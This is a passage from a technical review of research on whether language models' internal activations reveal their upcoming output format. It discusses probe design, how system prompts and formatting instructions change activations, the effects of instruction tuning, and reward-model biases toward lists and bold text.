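1. **Write the prompts.** Collect 2,400 requests from several sources, with 20 for each combination of 20 topics and 6 tasks. Remove wording that names a layout or nearly fixes one, such as "step by step" or "write a function". To check that the rest is open, train a pilot text baseline on other prompts and keep only requests for which it gives no format a probability above 80%. The comparison itself needs freshly trained baselines, because this selection favours prompts on which the pilot was uncertain. Replace the rejected requests to keep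 the groups equal.
2. **Add test prompts with known difficulties.** Include some obvious requests, which both the probe and the text baseline should get right, and some with misleading words, like the question about the Roman Senate.
3. **Record and sample.** Save the end-of-prompt state at every layer, then generate 50 responses per prompt with the same software settings. The standard error of each format's estimated share is then at most 7 percentage points. A fixed program labels the responses, and the shares become the probe's targets. They also determine the accuracy ceiling.
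4. **Split the data.** Hold out four topics at a time, so that five rounds cover all 20, then repeat the experiment with one task held out at a time. Choose the layer and the strength of any penalty within the training data. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this for its probes of whether a model will intervene or abstain.
5. **Train the comparisons.** Give each text baseline the same prompts and as much tuning as the probe.

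| Predictor's input | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing (most common format) | Some formats are simply frequent |
| Source, topic and task | The kind of request determines the format |
| Prompt length | Longer requests get different formats |
| TF-IDF of words and word pairs | The vocabulary gives the format away |
| Sentence embedding from another model | The general meaning is enough |
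| Probabilities of likely first tokens | The probe detects only the next token |
| Activations of an untrained copy | Any large network would do |

A sentence embedding is a vector that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. Sentence embeddings aren't always the strongest text baseline. In Choo and colleagues' main test, a classifier using words and short character sequences reached 86.0%, while the sentence-embedding baseline reached 84.1%.

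6. **Measure what the activations add.** Train a predictor on the best text features and the first-token probabilities, and another on these together with the activations. The main result is the drop in cross-entropy loss on held-out topics, with the gain in accuracy alongside it. Prompts on one topic resemble each other, so compute the confidence interval by resampling whole topics, and fix the smallest gain that will count before looking at any test results.
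7. **Repeat at a later position.** In *Why2Speak*, probes beat a TF-IDF baseline only modestly before the model had reasoned, but substantially afterwards. For responses with a lead-in, a probe just before the format onset can show whether the same happens with formats. The baseline then has to include the words of the lead-in, because a phrase such as "Here are three ways" gives away a list as surely as "Python function" gives away a code block.

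## How system prompts and formatting instructions change the internal state

A format probe trained under one system prompt may fail under another. Developers change their system prompts often, and many of the changes concern lists, headings and code blocks.

### Published formatting rules

Anthropic publishes current and older system prompts for its Claude apps, but not those for Claude Code or Claude Cowork (Willison, 2026). In Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prohibit bullets and numbered lists in reports, documents and explanations unless the user asks for a list or ranking. Anthropic's *System Prompts for Claude Fable 5* (June 2026) kept this rule and allowed lists elsewhere only if the user asked for them or the content made them "essential for clarity".

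Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (September 2026) is more permissive. It allows lists whenever they "help with clarity" and drops the special rule for reports, but it now rules out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares the two versions and partly blames the older rule for Fable 5's habit of packing curt, list-like points into dense paragraphs.

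These system prompts don't apply to Anthropic's API, which developers use to call the models from their own software. The same model can therefore answer the same question with bullets through the API and with paragraphs in the app.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, makes the format depend on whether a person or a program will use the output. In a chat with a person, the model should put code in a fenced block even if the response contains nothing else. If a program will process the output, the model should produce exactly what the request specifies, without surrounding text. In one example, a user asks for an HTML form "with no markdown formatting", and the right response is the bare code. If the request omits that phrase, the right response includes a greeting and a code fence.

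Pairs of prompts like this would suit a probing experiment, because a few words reverse the format while the task stays the same. But the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, so a researcher would still have to check what a model actually does. Outside researchers also can't record the activations of Claude or ChatGPT, so the available experiments use open-weight models and much shorter instructions.

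### Token position and layer

The activations for a prompt form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. We can therefore ask at which token a format choice forms, or in which layer. Ma and Rui's work on rhymes was mainly about tokens, since most of their models kept using the last word of the first line. For layers, Dong and colleagues found that response length is easiest to read in the middle ones.

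A system prompt comes at the start of the context, sometimes thousands of tokens before the response. Only attention can carry its content to the end of the prompt. In simplified form, the attention output at position t is

aₜ = Σ αₜⱼ V hⱼ, summed over all positions j ≤ t

where hⱼ is the vector at position j from the layer below, V is a learned matrix, and the weights αₜⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the system prompt contains "Respond only in bullet points". If the last prompt token gives a large weight to "bullet", information about bullets enters the end-of-prompt state directly. It can also arrive by relay, which takes at least two layers: the tokens of the user's message attend to the instruction in one layer, and the last token attends to them in a later one.

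Because tokens can't attend to anything after them, the activations of the system prompt's tokens are the same whatever the user asks. An unconditional instruction such as "Respond only in bullet points" can determine the format before the request begins, but the effect of a rule that allows lists where they help with clarity depends on the request. The model can combine that rule with the request only at the request's tokens or later, so the end-of-prompt state is a sensible place to look for the result.

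Attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on the system prompt reduces the weight on other tokens. Even a neutral system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." will therefore change the end-of-prompt state somewhat. To find out what a formatting instruction does, researchers need to compare it with both a neutral system prompt and no system prompt.

### How many layers a formatting instruction changes

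In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared system prompts in 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 general questions without a system prompt and with each of 20 short ones, four in each of five categories. The "minimal" prompts include an empty string and "You are a helpful assistant." The four "format" prompts require JSON with two named keys, bullet points only, exactly three sentences, or a response that starts with "ANSWER:".

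Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For one question and one layer, let X hold the activations without a system prompt, with one row per token, and let Y hold the activations of the same tokens with a system prompt. After subtracting the mean of each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent method is to make a table of the similarities between all pairs of tokens in each run and take the cosine similarity of the two tables. CKA is 1 if the tokens relate to one another in the same way in both runs, and 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common.

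For example, three tokens might have one-dimensional activations of −1, 0 and 1 in the first run. If the system prompt adds 5 to each, subtracting the mean removes the 5 and CKA is 1. If it instead changes the values to −1, 1 and 0, CKA is 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25.

Usama and Chang count a layer as changed if its CKA, averaged over the 100 questions, is below 0.95. The penetration depth of a system prompt s is the share of changed layers:

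Pen(s) = (number of layers with average CKA below 0.95) / L

where L is the number of layers. These are the averages for four of the categories in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Category | Example | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Bullet points only | 44.5% |
| Domain | A physics professor at MIT | 26.2% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

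In a model with 32 layers, 44.5% is about 14 layers and 4.9% is one or two. The difference between format and minimal prompts is statistically significant (p = 0.010 after correction for multiple comparisons). So short formatting instructions change the relations between tokens in many layers, while equally unobtrusive neutral text changes them in only a few.

The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on the cut-off. For OLMo-2-7B, the most affected model, overall penetration is 54.5% with a cut-off of 0.90 and 81.8% with 0.99, although the ranking of the models hardly changes. To justify 0.95, Usama and Chang measured CKA between halves of the data under identical prompts and got 0.997 ± 0.003. They say the cut-off is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but by their own figures it is about 16 below, (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003, which is still far outside the noise.

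They also argue that prompt length doesn't explain the differences, because its correlation with penetration was only 0.40 (p = 0.505). That p-value is what a correlation over the five category averages would give, and five points are too few to rule out an effect of length.

The format category is also mixed. Two of its prompts set a length or an opening word, and none calls for a table, headings or a code block. The closest prompt to a code block instruction is a persona prompt for an expert Python programmer who writes only code. Its penetration depth is 54.5%, higher than the format average.

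#### Early and late layers

Models differ in where the largest change occurs. Usama and Chang define a model's integration point as the step between layers where CKA falls most steeply. It lies in the first 6% of the layers in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, and in the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and the Qwen 2.5 models below 72 billion parameters.

The term "integration point" is misleading for some of these models. Overall, 22 of OLMo-2-7B's 32 layers are below the cut-off. At most two layers lie in the last 6%, so at least 20 of the changed layers come before the supposed integration point. A steep fall at the very end may also occur simply because the last layers turn the activations into a prediction of the next token, and an instruction to start with "ANSWER:" changes that token.

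These results also don't show at which token the model chooses a format. CKA covers all the compared tokens together, and the end-of-prompt state is only one row. A formatting instruction could reorganise the states for the user's words and barely change the end-of-prompt state, or the reverse. The differences between models suggest that researchers should select the best layer for a format probe separately for each model.

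### Recognising the instruction

Usama and Chang also trained a probe to identify the category of the system prompt. For each question, they subtracted the activation without a system prompt from the activation with one:

d = h(with system prompt) − h(without)

A linear probe then assigned this difference to one of the five categories. Its accuracy averaged 97.8% over the layers of the 14 smaller models and was above 85% in every layer. Always guessing one of the largest categories would give 21%, since each has 4 of the 19 prompts (the empty string was left out).

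This probe predicts the category of the instruction, not the format of the response. If the system prompt is "Respond only in bullet points", the label is "format" whether the model writes bullet points or three paragraphs. A program could find the label from the input alone by comparing the system prompt with a list of 19 texts.

The probe may not have learned what formatting instructions have in common. The data consist of 1,900 differences, one for each combination of 100 questions and 19 system prompts. Usama and Chang report five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, but they don't say that they kept all the examples for each system prompt in the same fold. A random split would put about 80 of the 100 examples for "Respond only in bullet points" into the training data and 20 into the test data, so the probe could succeed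 by recognising the 19 individual prompts.

One check would be to divide the 19 prompts into five arbitrary groups and train the probe to predict the group. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the original score would not be evidence that the probe detects categories. A better test is to hold out whole prompts, for instance by training on three of the format prompts and testing on the fourth, the one about bullets. With only four prompts per category, the result would be very uncertain, so a proper study would need dozens of differently worded instructions for each format.

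The probe succeeds in every layer, while CKA falls only in some. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode the category everywhere but restructure their computation selectively. The contrast may instead reflect what the two methods can measure. If a system prompt adds the same vector to every token, CKA stays at exactly 1, as in the example with the added 5, while a probe can easily detect the vector. This matters for formats because a direction that makes lists more likely could shift many tokens by similar amounts, and CKA would barely change.

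### Replacing the changed layers

To test whether the changed layers affect the response, Usama and Chang used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. They gave each model ten requests for Python code, such as a function that checks whether a number is prime, under each system prompt. They then patched activations from the run without a system prompt into the five layers with the lowest CKA and, in a separate run, into the five with the highest.

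The researchers scored each response by the share of its lines that looked like code, judging by indentation, brackets and keywords. In the three models with 32 billion parameters or more, patching the most changed layers shifted this share by over 0.42, while patching the least changed layers shifted it by less than 0.03. In 13 of the 14 smaller models, patching the most changed layers also produced the larger shift, by more than the 0.01 margin they required.

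Much of this difference would be expected even if the changed layers had no special role. Patching changes a layer's activations only as much as they differ between the two runs, so patching a layer where they are nearly the same should hardly change the response. A fair comparison would match the size of the change, for example by adding a random change of equal length to each set of layers.

Depth is another possible explanation. After a patch in an early layer, later layers can attend to the system prompt again and recover the instruction, but few layers remain to do this after a patch near the end. So in models whose CKA falls most in the last layers, the layers that change most may also be the ones where any patch would have the largest effect.

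The score is rough. JSON has brackets and indentation too, so a switch from Python to JSON might barely change the score, while garbled output could change it considerably. And since all ten requests call for code, the test doesn't give the model an open choice of format. The large effects show that the patched activations carried some of the system prompt's influence on the response, but not that the model chose a format in those layers.

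### The same rule in the system prompt and the user's message

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested whether it matters where an instruction stands. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules and checked the responses with fixed programs. Some pairs concern output format, including bulleted or numbered lists, numbered sections or flowing prose, and JSON or plain English. Others concern language, tone or wording. They gave eight models 50 tasks in four arrangements:

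- one rule in the system prompt and only the task in the user's message;
- one rule in the user's message and no system prompt;
- one rule in the system prompt and its opposite in the user's message;
- both rules in the user's message.

With a single rule in either place, every model complied more than 94% of the time on average. When the rules conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. *Control Illusion* (2025) likewise found that models resolve even simple formatting conflicts inconsistently.

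Some of this is a preference for one rule over the other, or for whichever comes first, regardless of the system prompt's status. To isolate the effect of the system prompt, Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared the plain conflict with a version that puts both rules in the user's message. Placing a rule in the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, gpt-oss-20b 20 points more often and Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less often. Gemma-3-27B, whose chat template has no system role and puts the text into the user's turn, showed almost no effect (+2 points).

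#### Predicting which rule will win

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then probed Llama-3.1-8B at the last prompt token to predict whether the response would follow the system prompt or the user. Unlike Usama and Chang's label, this one describes what the model goes on to do. Conflicting instructions are also useful for studying formats because the prompt names both formats, so a probe can't predict which one the response will use just by detecting the word "bulleted".

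The best probe, at layer 26, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, which is the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes. With shuffled labels, it fell to about 0.50. A baseline classifier reached 0.80 using only the pair of rules, which one came from the system prompt and which from the user, and the wording around them. The best probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b beat the same kind of baseline by 20 and 16 points, but they used the first or last generated token instead of the end of the prompt.

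The baseline was probably too weak. A model that always chooses plain English over JSON would follow whichever instruction specifies plain English, whether it comes from the system prompt or the user. To predict this, a classifier has to consider the pair of rules together with their assignment, meaning which rule is in the system prompt and which comes from the user. The baseline was a logistic regression that received the pair and the assignment as separate inputs and added up their effects, so it couldn't represent this pattern. A separate input for each of the 82 combinations would fix this.

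In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes at the last token of the system prompt also scored well, even though that token can't attend to the user's message. Those probes can't have detected how the model resolved a conflict with the user's message, so they must have relied on the system prompt's text, which reveals the rule and how forcefully it is worded. The end-of-prompt probe can use the same information, so part of its 17-point advantage over the baseline may come from the preferences that the baseline missed.

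The probe, like Ashok and May's format tests, has no control for the next token, so when it distinguishes JSON from plain English, it may be detecting only that the next token is an opening brace. Comparing numbered sections with flowing prose would be more informative, because the format may appear only after an introduction. A single score for all 41 pairs doesn't show how well the probe did on pairs like this.

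### Adding a system prompt to a trained probe

A researcher can train a format probe on requests without a system prompt, then test it on the same kinds of requests with the system prompt "Answer in paragraphs." If the probe has learned which requests usually lead to lists, it will keep predicting lists, because the requests haven't changed. If it detects the format the model is preparing to write, its predictions should change along with the responses.

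The difference could be large. Suppose that, without a system prompt, 1,000 requests lead to 600 lists and 400 prose answers, and a probe predicts all of them correctly. Adding the new instruction in a system prompt reduces the lists to 20, all for requests that led to lists before. A probe that depends only on the request will still predict 600 lists. It will be right about the 400 requests that led to prose both times and the 20 that still lead to lists, so its accuracy will fall to 42%.

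A probe could also fail because the system prompt moves the activations in a way that has nothing to do with format. For a linear probe, the log-odds of a list over prose are

log(p_list / p_prose) = (w_list − w_prose) · h + (b_list − b_prose)

If the system prompt adds a vector δ to the state h, the probe's log-odds of a list versus prose change by (w_list − w_prose) · δ. A neutral system prompt might happen to lower them by 3. If list and prose are the only two formats, a request whose log-odds fall from 1 to −2 would see the probe's probability of a list fall from 73% to 12%, even if the model still writes a list.

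If δ is the same for every request, the ranking of the requests doesn't change, so the probe's AUROC stays the same as long as the responses do. Its accuracy may still fall sharply, but refitting the constants b on a few examples would restore it. If δ varies between requests, as it may with a conditional rule, the probe will probably need new training data.

We can't tell from CKA which of these will happen. Adding the same vector to every token's activations can reverse a probe's predictions, and rotating all the activations can make the probe useless, yet both leave CKA at 1. A penetration depth of 44.5% therefore doesn't mean that a format probe would fail in 44.5% of the layers, or that it would work in the others.

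No published study appears to have trained a format probe without a system prompt and then tested it with one. The nearest evidence comes from Balp-Straffon and colleagues, who tested whether probes transfer between kinds of rule, such as from formatting to tone. For Qwen2.5-7B, average balanced accuracy was 0.68 when the kind of rule stayed the same and 0.50, which is chance, when it changed. For gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56. Probes trained at the last token of the system prompt also performed at about chance when tested at other positions, and vice versa. These results suggest that a probe can depend heavily on the instructions and positions in its training data, but all the conflicts used for probing included a system prompt, so the results don't test the effect of adding one.

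The method used to train the probe may matter too. On Llama-3.1-8B, three methods produced probes that separated the outcomes, but the probes' directions were very different, with average absolute cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30. The same δ could therefore shift one probe's predictions and leave another's almost unchanged.

A direct test would run the same requests under several system prompts and label each response anew:

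| Instruction | If the probe relies on the request | If the probe detects the upcoming format |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accurate | Accurate |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Accurate, apart from any irrelevant shift | Accurate, apart from any irrelevant shift |
| "Answer in paragraphs." in the system prompt | Keeps predicting lists | Predicts prose |
| "Answer in paragraphs." in the user's message | May keep predicting lists | Predicts prose |
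| "Use a list only where it helps with clarity." | Wrong where the rule changes the format | Accurate |

The conditional rule is the most useful of these instructions. Under a strict instruction, nearly every response is prose, so a predictor that always answers "prose" is almost always right. A conditional rule produces both lists and prose, so a probe has to identify the requests for which the model changes its format. The text baseline should receive the system prompt along with the request, and both predictors should be tested on instructions whose wording didn't occur in their training data.

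## What instruction tuning adds

Most of the evidence so far comes from instruction-tuned models. Their base versions have already learned from huge numbers of web pages where recipes have numbered steps, software manuals have headings and code blocks, and product comparisons have tables. An early format choice could therefore originate in two ways. Under the creation hypothesis, a base model's state at the end of a request carries no information about the coming layout, and tuning adds it. Under the strengthening hypothesis, the base model already associates kinds of request with kinds of layout, and tuning makes one layout much more likely than the others.

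A probe may score higher on the tuned model only because that model's choice of format is more predictable. Suppose a base model answers a certain kind of request with a list half the time and prose the other half, while the tuned version writes a list 95% of the time. A perfect probe would correctly predict the format of about 50% of the base model's sampled responses and 95% of the tuned model's, even if both models' internal states encoded the probabilities exactly. A fair comparison therefore needs the highest accuracy possible on each model as well as the probe's score.

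### Small bans with large effects

The boldest case for creation is that of Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*. They gave models 40 requests, including a comparison of Python and JavaScript, with and without an extra sentence that banned something small. The eight bans covered commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", five linking words such as "however", commas with colons, and commas with lists. GPT-4o then rated pairs of responses for comprehensiveness. These are the average changes over all eight bans:

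| Model | Tuned version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −17.4% | −11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.9% | −8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −48.1% | +7% |

Four other tuned models lost between 31% and 38%. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which responses were written under a ban, ranked the three models in the table in the same order.

Banning commas cut the tuned Llama model's average response from 685 tokens to 297. It also lowered a formatting score, based on bold text, headings, code blocks and bullets, from 2.3 to 0.4 out of 4. A heading needs no comma, so the model dropped formatting that the ban still allowed. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches a narrow set of response templates. When a ban blocks a token that the templates rely on, the model writes a short paragraph instead.

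They also conclude that tuning introduces this fragility, because the base models' scores changed so little. But their compliance figures cover only the tuned Llama and Qwen models, which avoided commas in 99.2% and 97.5% of responses. A base model that ignores the comma ban will write much the same text with or without it, so its stable scores may reflect poor instruction following rather than robust planning.

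### The ban on lists

Only one of the single bans concerns output format directly. It rules out bullet points, numbered lists and dashes used as bullets, and it ends with "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs." GPT-4o's ratings for this ban were:

| Model | Change in comprehensiveness | Comparisons won by the unrestricted response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | −16.8% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tuned | −18.4% | 98% |
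| Mistral-7B, tuned | −2.8% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −15.4% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | +12% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | +16% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, base | −6% | 50% |

For all four tuned models, this was the mildest of the eight bans. The tuned Llama and Qwen models obeyed it in every response.

Adding the list ban to the comma ban reduced the loss from 71.0% to 51.0% for Qwen, from 31.0% to 26.6% for Llama and from 23.5% to 10.9% for Mistral. If blocked templates caused the collapse, a second ban should have increased the loss. The wording of the bans is a better explanation, because only the list ban tells the model what to write instead. Adding "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs" to the comma ban, without mentioning lists, would test this.

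Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also had GPT-4o extract factual claims from the unrestricted responses and look for them in the restricted ones. When lists were banned, the tuned models' responses were 89% as long but contained only 58% of the claims, and the researchers count the missing claims as lost content. However, two unrestricted responses to the same question would also differ in their claims, and the comparison lacks a baseline for this difference. Mistral's list-free responses were slightly longer than its originals and still contained only 59% of their claims, so ordinary variation between samples could account for much of the gap.

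The gains in two base models, measured on 40 comparisons per model, are weak evidence that models can act on a formatting instruction before any tuning.

### Rewriting, opening words and greetings

To find out whether the tuned models were unable to write long responses under a ban, the researchers tried a two-pass test on ten requests. The model first answered freely and then rewrote its own answer without commas, or without "the". The percentages compare the length with that of the free answer:

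| Tuned model | Ban in the original request | Rewrite under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |

In one example, Qwen explained vaccines in 402 words with seven numbered steps. With "the" banned from the start, it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words. Its rewrite of the 402-word answer had 323 words and kept all seven steps.

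The models can evidently write long, structured text under these bans, although Qwen recovered only 40% of its length when commas were banned. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the short answers a planning failure. But the rewriting prompt includes a complete answer, with its layout, and an instruction to stay comprehensive, both of which the original prompt lacks. Adding that instruction to a single-pass request would show how much of the recovery comes from the instruction alone.

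They also measured how soon the restricted and unrestricted responses part ways. For five requests and two bans, they compared the next-token probabilities P and Q in the two runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

where M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Over the first three response tokens it averaged between 0.46 and 0.54 in the three models. Over tokens 4 to 10 it rose to between 0.78 and 0.98.

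The later values are unsurprising, because any two responses with different openings would diverge. Only the first token isolates the effect of the prompt. Llama's responses already differed there. Without a ban, it began an explanation of gradient descent with a bold title, and with a ban it began "Gradient descent is a way to find". The end-of-prompt state must therefore differ enough to produce asterisks in one case and a word in the other. This difference is an imminent-emission signal, which a probe could use without any information about the rest of the response. To test for commitment, researchers could start the response under the ban with the bold title and see whether the long, formatted version follows.

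A ban on greetings comes closer to such a test. Models had to start with the first substantive sentence and not open with phrases such as "Certainly!" Qwen's average response shrank from 448 words to 113, and comprehensiveness fell by 40.4% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama. The researchers infer that the greeting triggers the detailed template. Yet Qwen's unrestricted answer about vaccines opens with "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system", so it had no greeting to remove. Instructions unrelated to the opening also reduced comprehensiveness. It fell by 12.6% for Llama and 20.2% for Qwen with a professional tone, and by about 26% for each with hedged language. A simpler explanation is that these models write less when a request carries almost any extra restriction.

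### What the length probes detected

The probing experiment used the 40 requests in three versions: unchanged, with the comma ban, and with the ban on "the". That makes 120 prompts, none of which banned lists. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues recorded the state at the last prompt token in five layers and trained ridge regressions to predict response length, with five-fold cross-validation. The best results were:

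| Model | R² | Loss of comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 0.514 | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 0.747 | 25.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B, tuned | 0.848 | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, tuned | 0.940 | 37.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tuned | 0.925 | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −4.04 | |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | −0.59 | |

From this they conclude that the decision to write a short response is present before generation begins, and that tuning put it there.

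The tuned models' scores may come mainly from recognising the added sentence. A predictor that knows only which version of the prompt it has, and guesses the average length for that version, reaches

R² = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

where V_between is the variance of the three average lengths and V_within is the average variance of the lengths around them. In the two-pass test, the comma ban cut Qwen's responses to 9% of their normal length, and the ban on "the" cut them to 16%. With the normal length set to 1, V_between is 0.171. Suppose that, within each version, lengths have a standard deviation of 20% of their average. V_within is then 0.014 and R² is 0.93. The same calculation for Llama, whose responses shrank to 51% and 46%, gives 0.75.

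The actual probes scored 0.925 and 0.747. The 20% spread is an assumption, and Mistral's lower score would require a spread of about 32%. But a predictor could match these probes without any information about the length of the answer to a particular question.

This also explains why R² rises with the severity of the collapse, with a correlation of 0.92 across five models. When a ban shortens responses more, the added sentence explains more of the variation in length. Qwen's probe reached an R² of 0.766 even at the first layer, where the model can have done little beyond encoding the words of the instruction.

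The researchers chose length as the target because they saw that telling the versions apart would be trivial. This choice doesn't solve the problem when the version largely determines length, but scoring the 40 unchanged requests separately would. Dong and colleagues probed for length on ordinary requests without such bans, so their results for tuned models are better evidence that the end-of-prompt state carries information about length.

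### Negative scores in base models

An R² of −4.04 means that the probe's squared error was about five times that of always guessing the mean. It doesn't mean that the base model's state lacked the information. Ridge regression chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ(yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is a response length, hᵢ the corresponding activation and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights. If the activations contained nothing useful, a large enough λ would shrink the weights toward zero. The probe would then predict roughly the mean every time, and R² would be close to 0. A score far below 0 indicates that the regression fitted noise.

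The base-model probes had 30 examples, compared with 120 for the tuned models, so each round of cross-validation trained a base-model probe on just 24 vectors, each with thousands of dimensions. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the negative result unambiguous regardless of sample size, but a tuned model's probe might also score below zero with 24 training examples. They could check this by repeating the tuned-model analysis with only 30 of the 120 examples.

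The base models' labels were harder to predict as well. If the bans barely affected the length of their responses, V_between was small, and the probe could gain little by recognising the added sentence. Base models also tend to ramble, and the length of a response that runs to the 1,024-token limit reflects the limit rather than the request.

Dong and colleagues' probes did predict length in four base models, including close relatives of the two with negative scores, though less well than in the tuned versions. They infer that pretraining already gives models information about the content of a coming response, but that tuning must reinforce information about its structure. The length results favour the view that tuning strengthens information about length rather than creating it. But there was no text baseline to rule out the possibility that some of the base models' scores come from the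 wording of the requests, and nobody has run the corresponding test for format.

### Markdown before tuning

Models can produce these layouts without instruction tuning. When Freeburg compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics, the base model produced 28 markdown features (3.4 per 1,000 words) and the tuned model produced 5 (0.5 per 1,000 words). Tuning seems to have reduced formatting in this case, which is consistent with both hypotheses about early choice. Freeburg attributes the markdown habit to web sources such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, where people normally write in markdown.

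The size of the difference is very uncertain because formatting features come in clusters. A model that writes one bullet usually writes several, so a few heavily formatted essays could account for most of the 28.

The study's main experiment tested how easily twelve tuned models stop using markdown when told to. Half the essay requests ended with an instruction to write only flowing prose, without headings, bullets, bold text or lists. Eleven models then used no markdown, although GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B had used none without the instruction either. The exception, Claude Haiku 3.5, went from 5.4 markdown features per 1,000 words to 0.9. The instruction had less effect on other habits. GPT-4.1, for example, stopped using markdown but still wrote 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, down from 10.6.

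These models can switch off visible formatting on request while keeping other features of their style. This is consistent with the models making a layout choice that the prompt can override as a whole. But the experiment didn't test base models in the prose-only condition, so it can't show whether this control comes from tuning.

### One stage of tuning at a time

"Instruction tuning" usually covers several kinds of training, and Qiu and colleagues compared models after each of them. They used OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers have released the intermediate versions. Both go through the same stages:

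- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example responses.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards responses that a program can check, such as correct answers to maths problems.

The researchers sampled responses to 263 open-ended prompts at each stage and measured how much the two families differed. Many differences in layout and phrasing became pronounced at SFT. By RLVR, the families differed even more often in whether they used headings, but their list density had become more similar. The content of their responses also became more similar after SFT, with a distance based on sentence embeddings falling from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR.

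Later training therefore changes headings and lists in different ways, rather than simply adding formatting or making every model's formatting alike. The families may differ after SFT partly because their base models differ, since Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 has its own base model. The changes after SFT can't come from the base models, because each family's base model stays the same.

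Base models were harder to include because they often fail to answer a bare question. Qiu and colleagues therefore put three worked examples before each request. One version of the examples kept their markdown, such as bold labels for a film title and its opposite, and the other removed the markup but kept the words.

| Base model | Responses discarded, formatted examples | Responses discarded, stripped examples |
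|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0% | 17.7% |

The filter removed irrelevant, unfinished or garbled responses. Stripping the markup roughly doubled the discards for Llama 3.1 8B and raised them even more for OLMo 3 7B, perhaps because formatting helps a base model recognise where an answer starts and stops. The remaining responses in the stripped version are therefore a more selective sample. The researchers treat both versions as reference points rather than as a stage directly comparable with SFT.

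The examples also complicate a probing study. If all three contain bullets, the prompt reveals the likely format, and a probe can read it from the base model's state even if the model learned no tendency in pretraining to use that format for that kind of request. Examples stripped of formatting push the model toward prose in the same way. A better prompt would mix formats, such as a list, a table and a paragraph, and rotate their order so that the last example isn't always the same kind.

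### How preference training rewards formatting

Preference training can favour lists and headings even if nobody asks for them. In one common method, developers train a reward model, which gives each response a score r, on pairs of responses labelled with the preferred one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into a probability of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

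If the preferred responses in the data contain more lists, the reward model can fit the labels partly by scoring lists higher. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes this effect for length. In open preference datasets, the longer response is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, and reward models trained on them turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also traces such biases to the training data, using response pairs that isolate a single feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) names bold text and paragraph breaks as possible biases.

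A reward model can learn to prefer certain formatting from a very small share of its training data. An experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added two kinds of biased pair to a cleaned dataset. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the label favoured a bold response over an otherwise identical plain one, and in 1.4% it favoured a list. The standard reward model then preferred bold responses 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Because the responses in each bold pair differed only in formatting, the model could not have learned the preference for bold from their content.

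The next step is to train the chat model toward high scores, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point π₀. In theory, the best compromise is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

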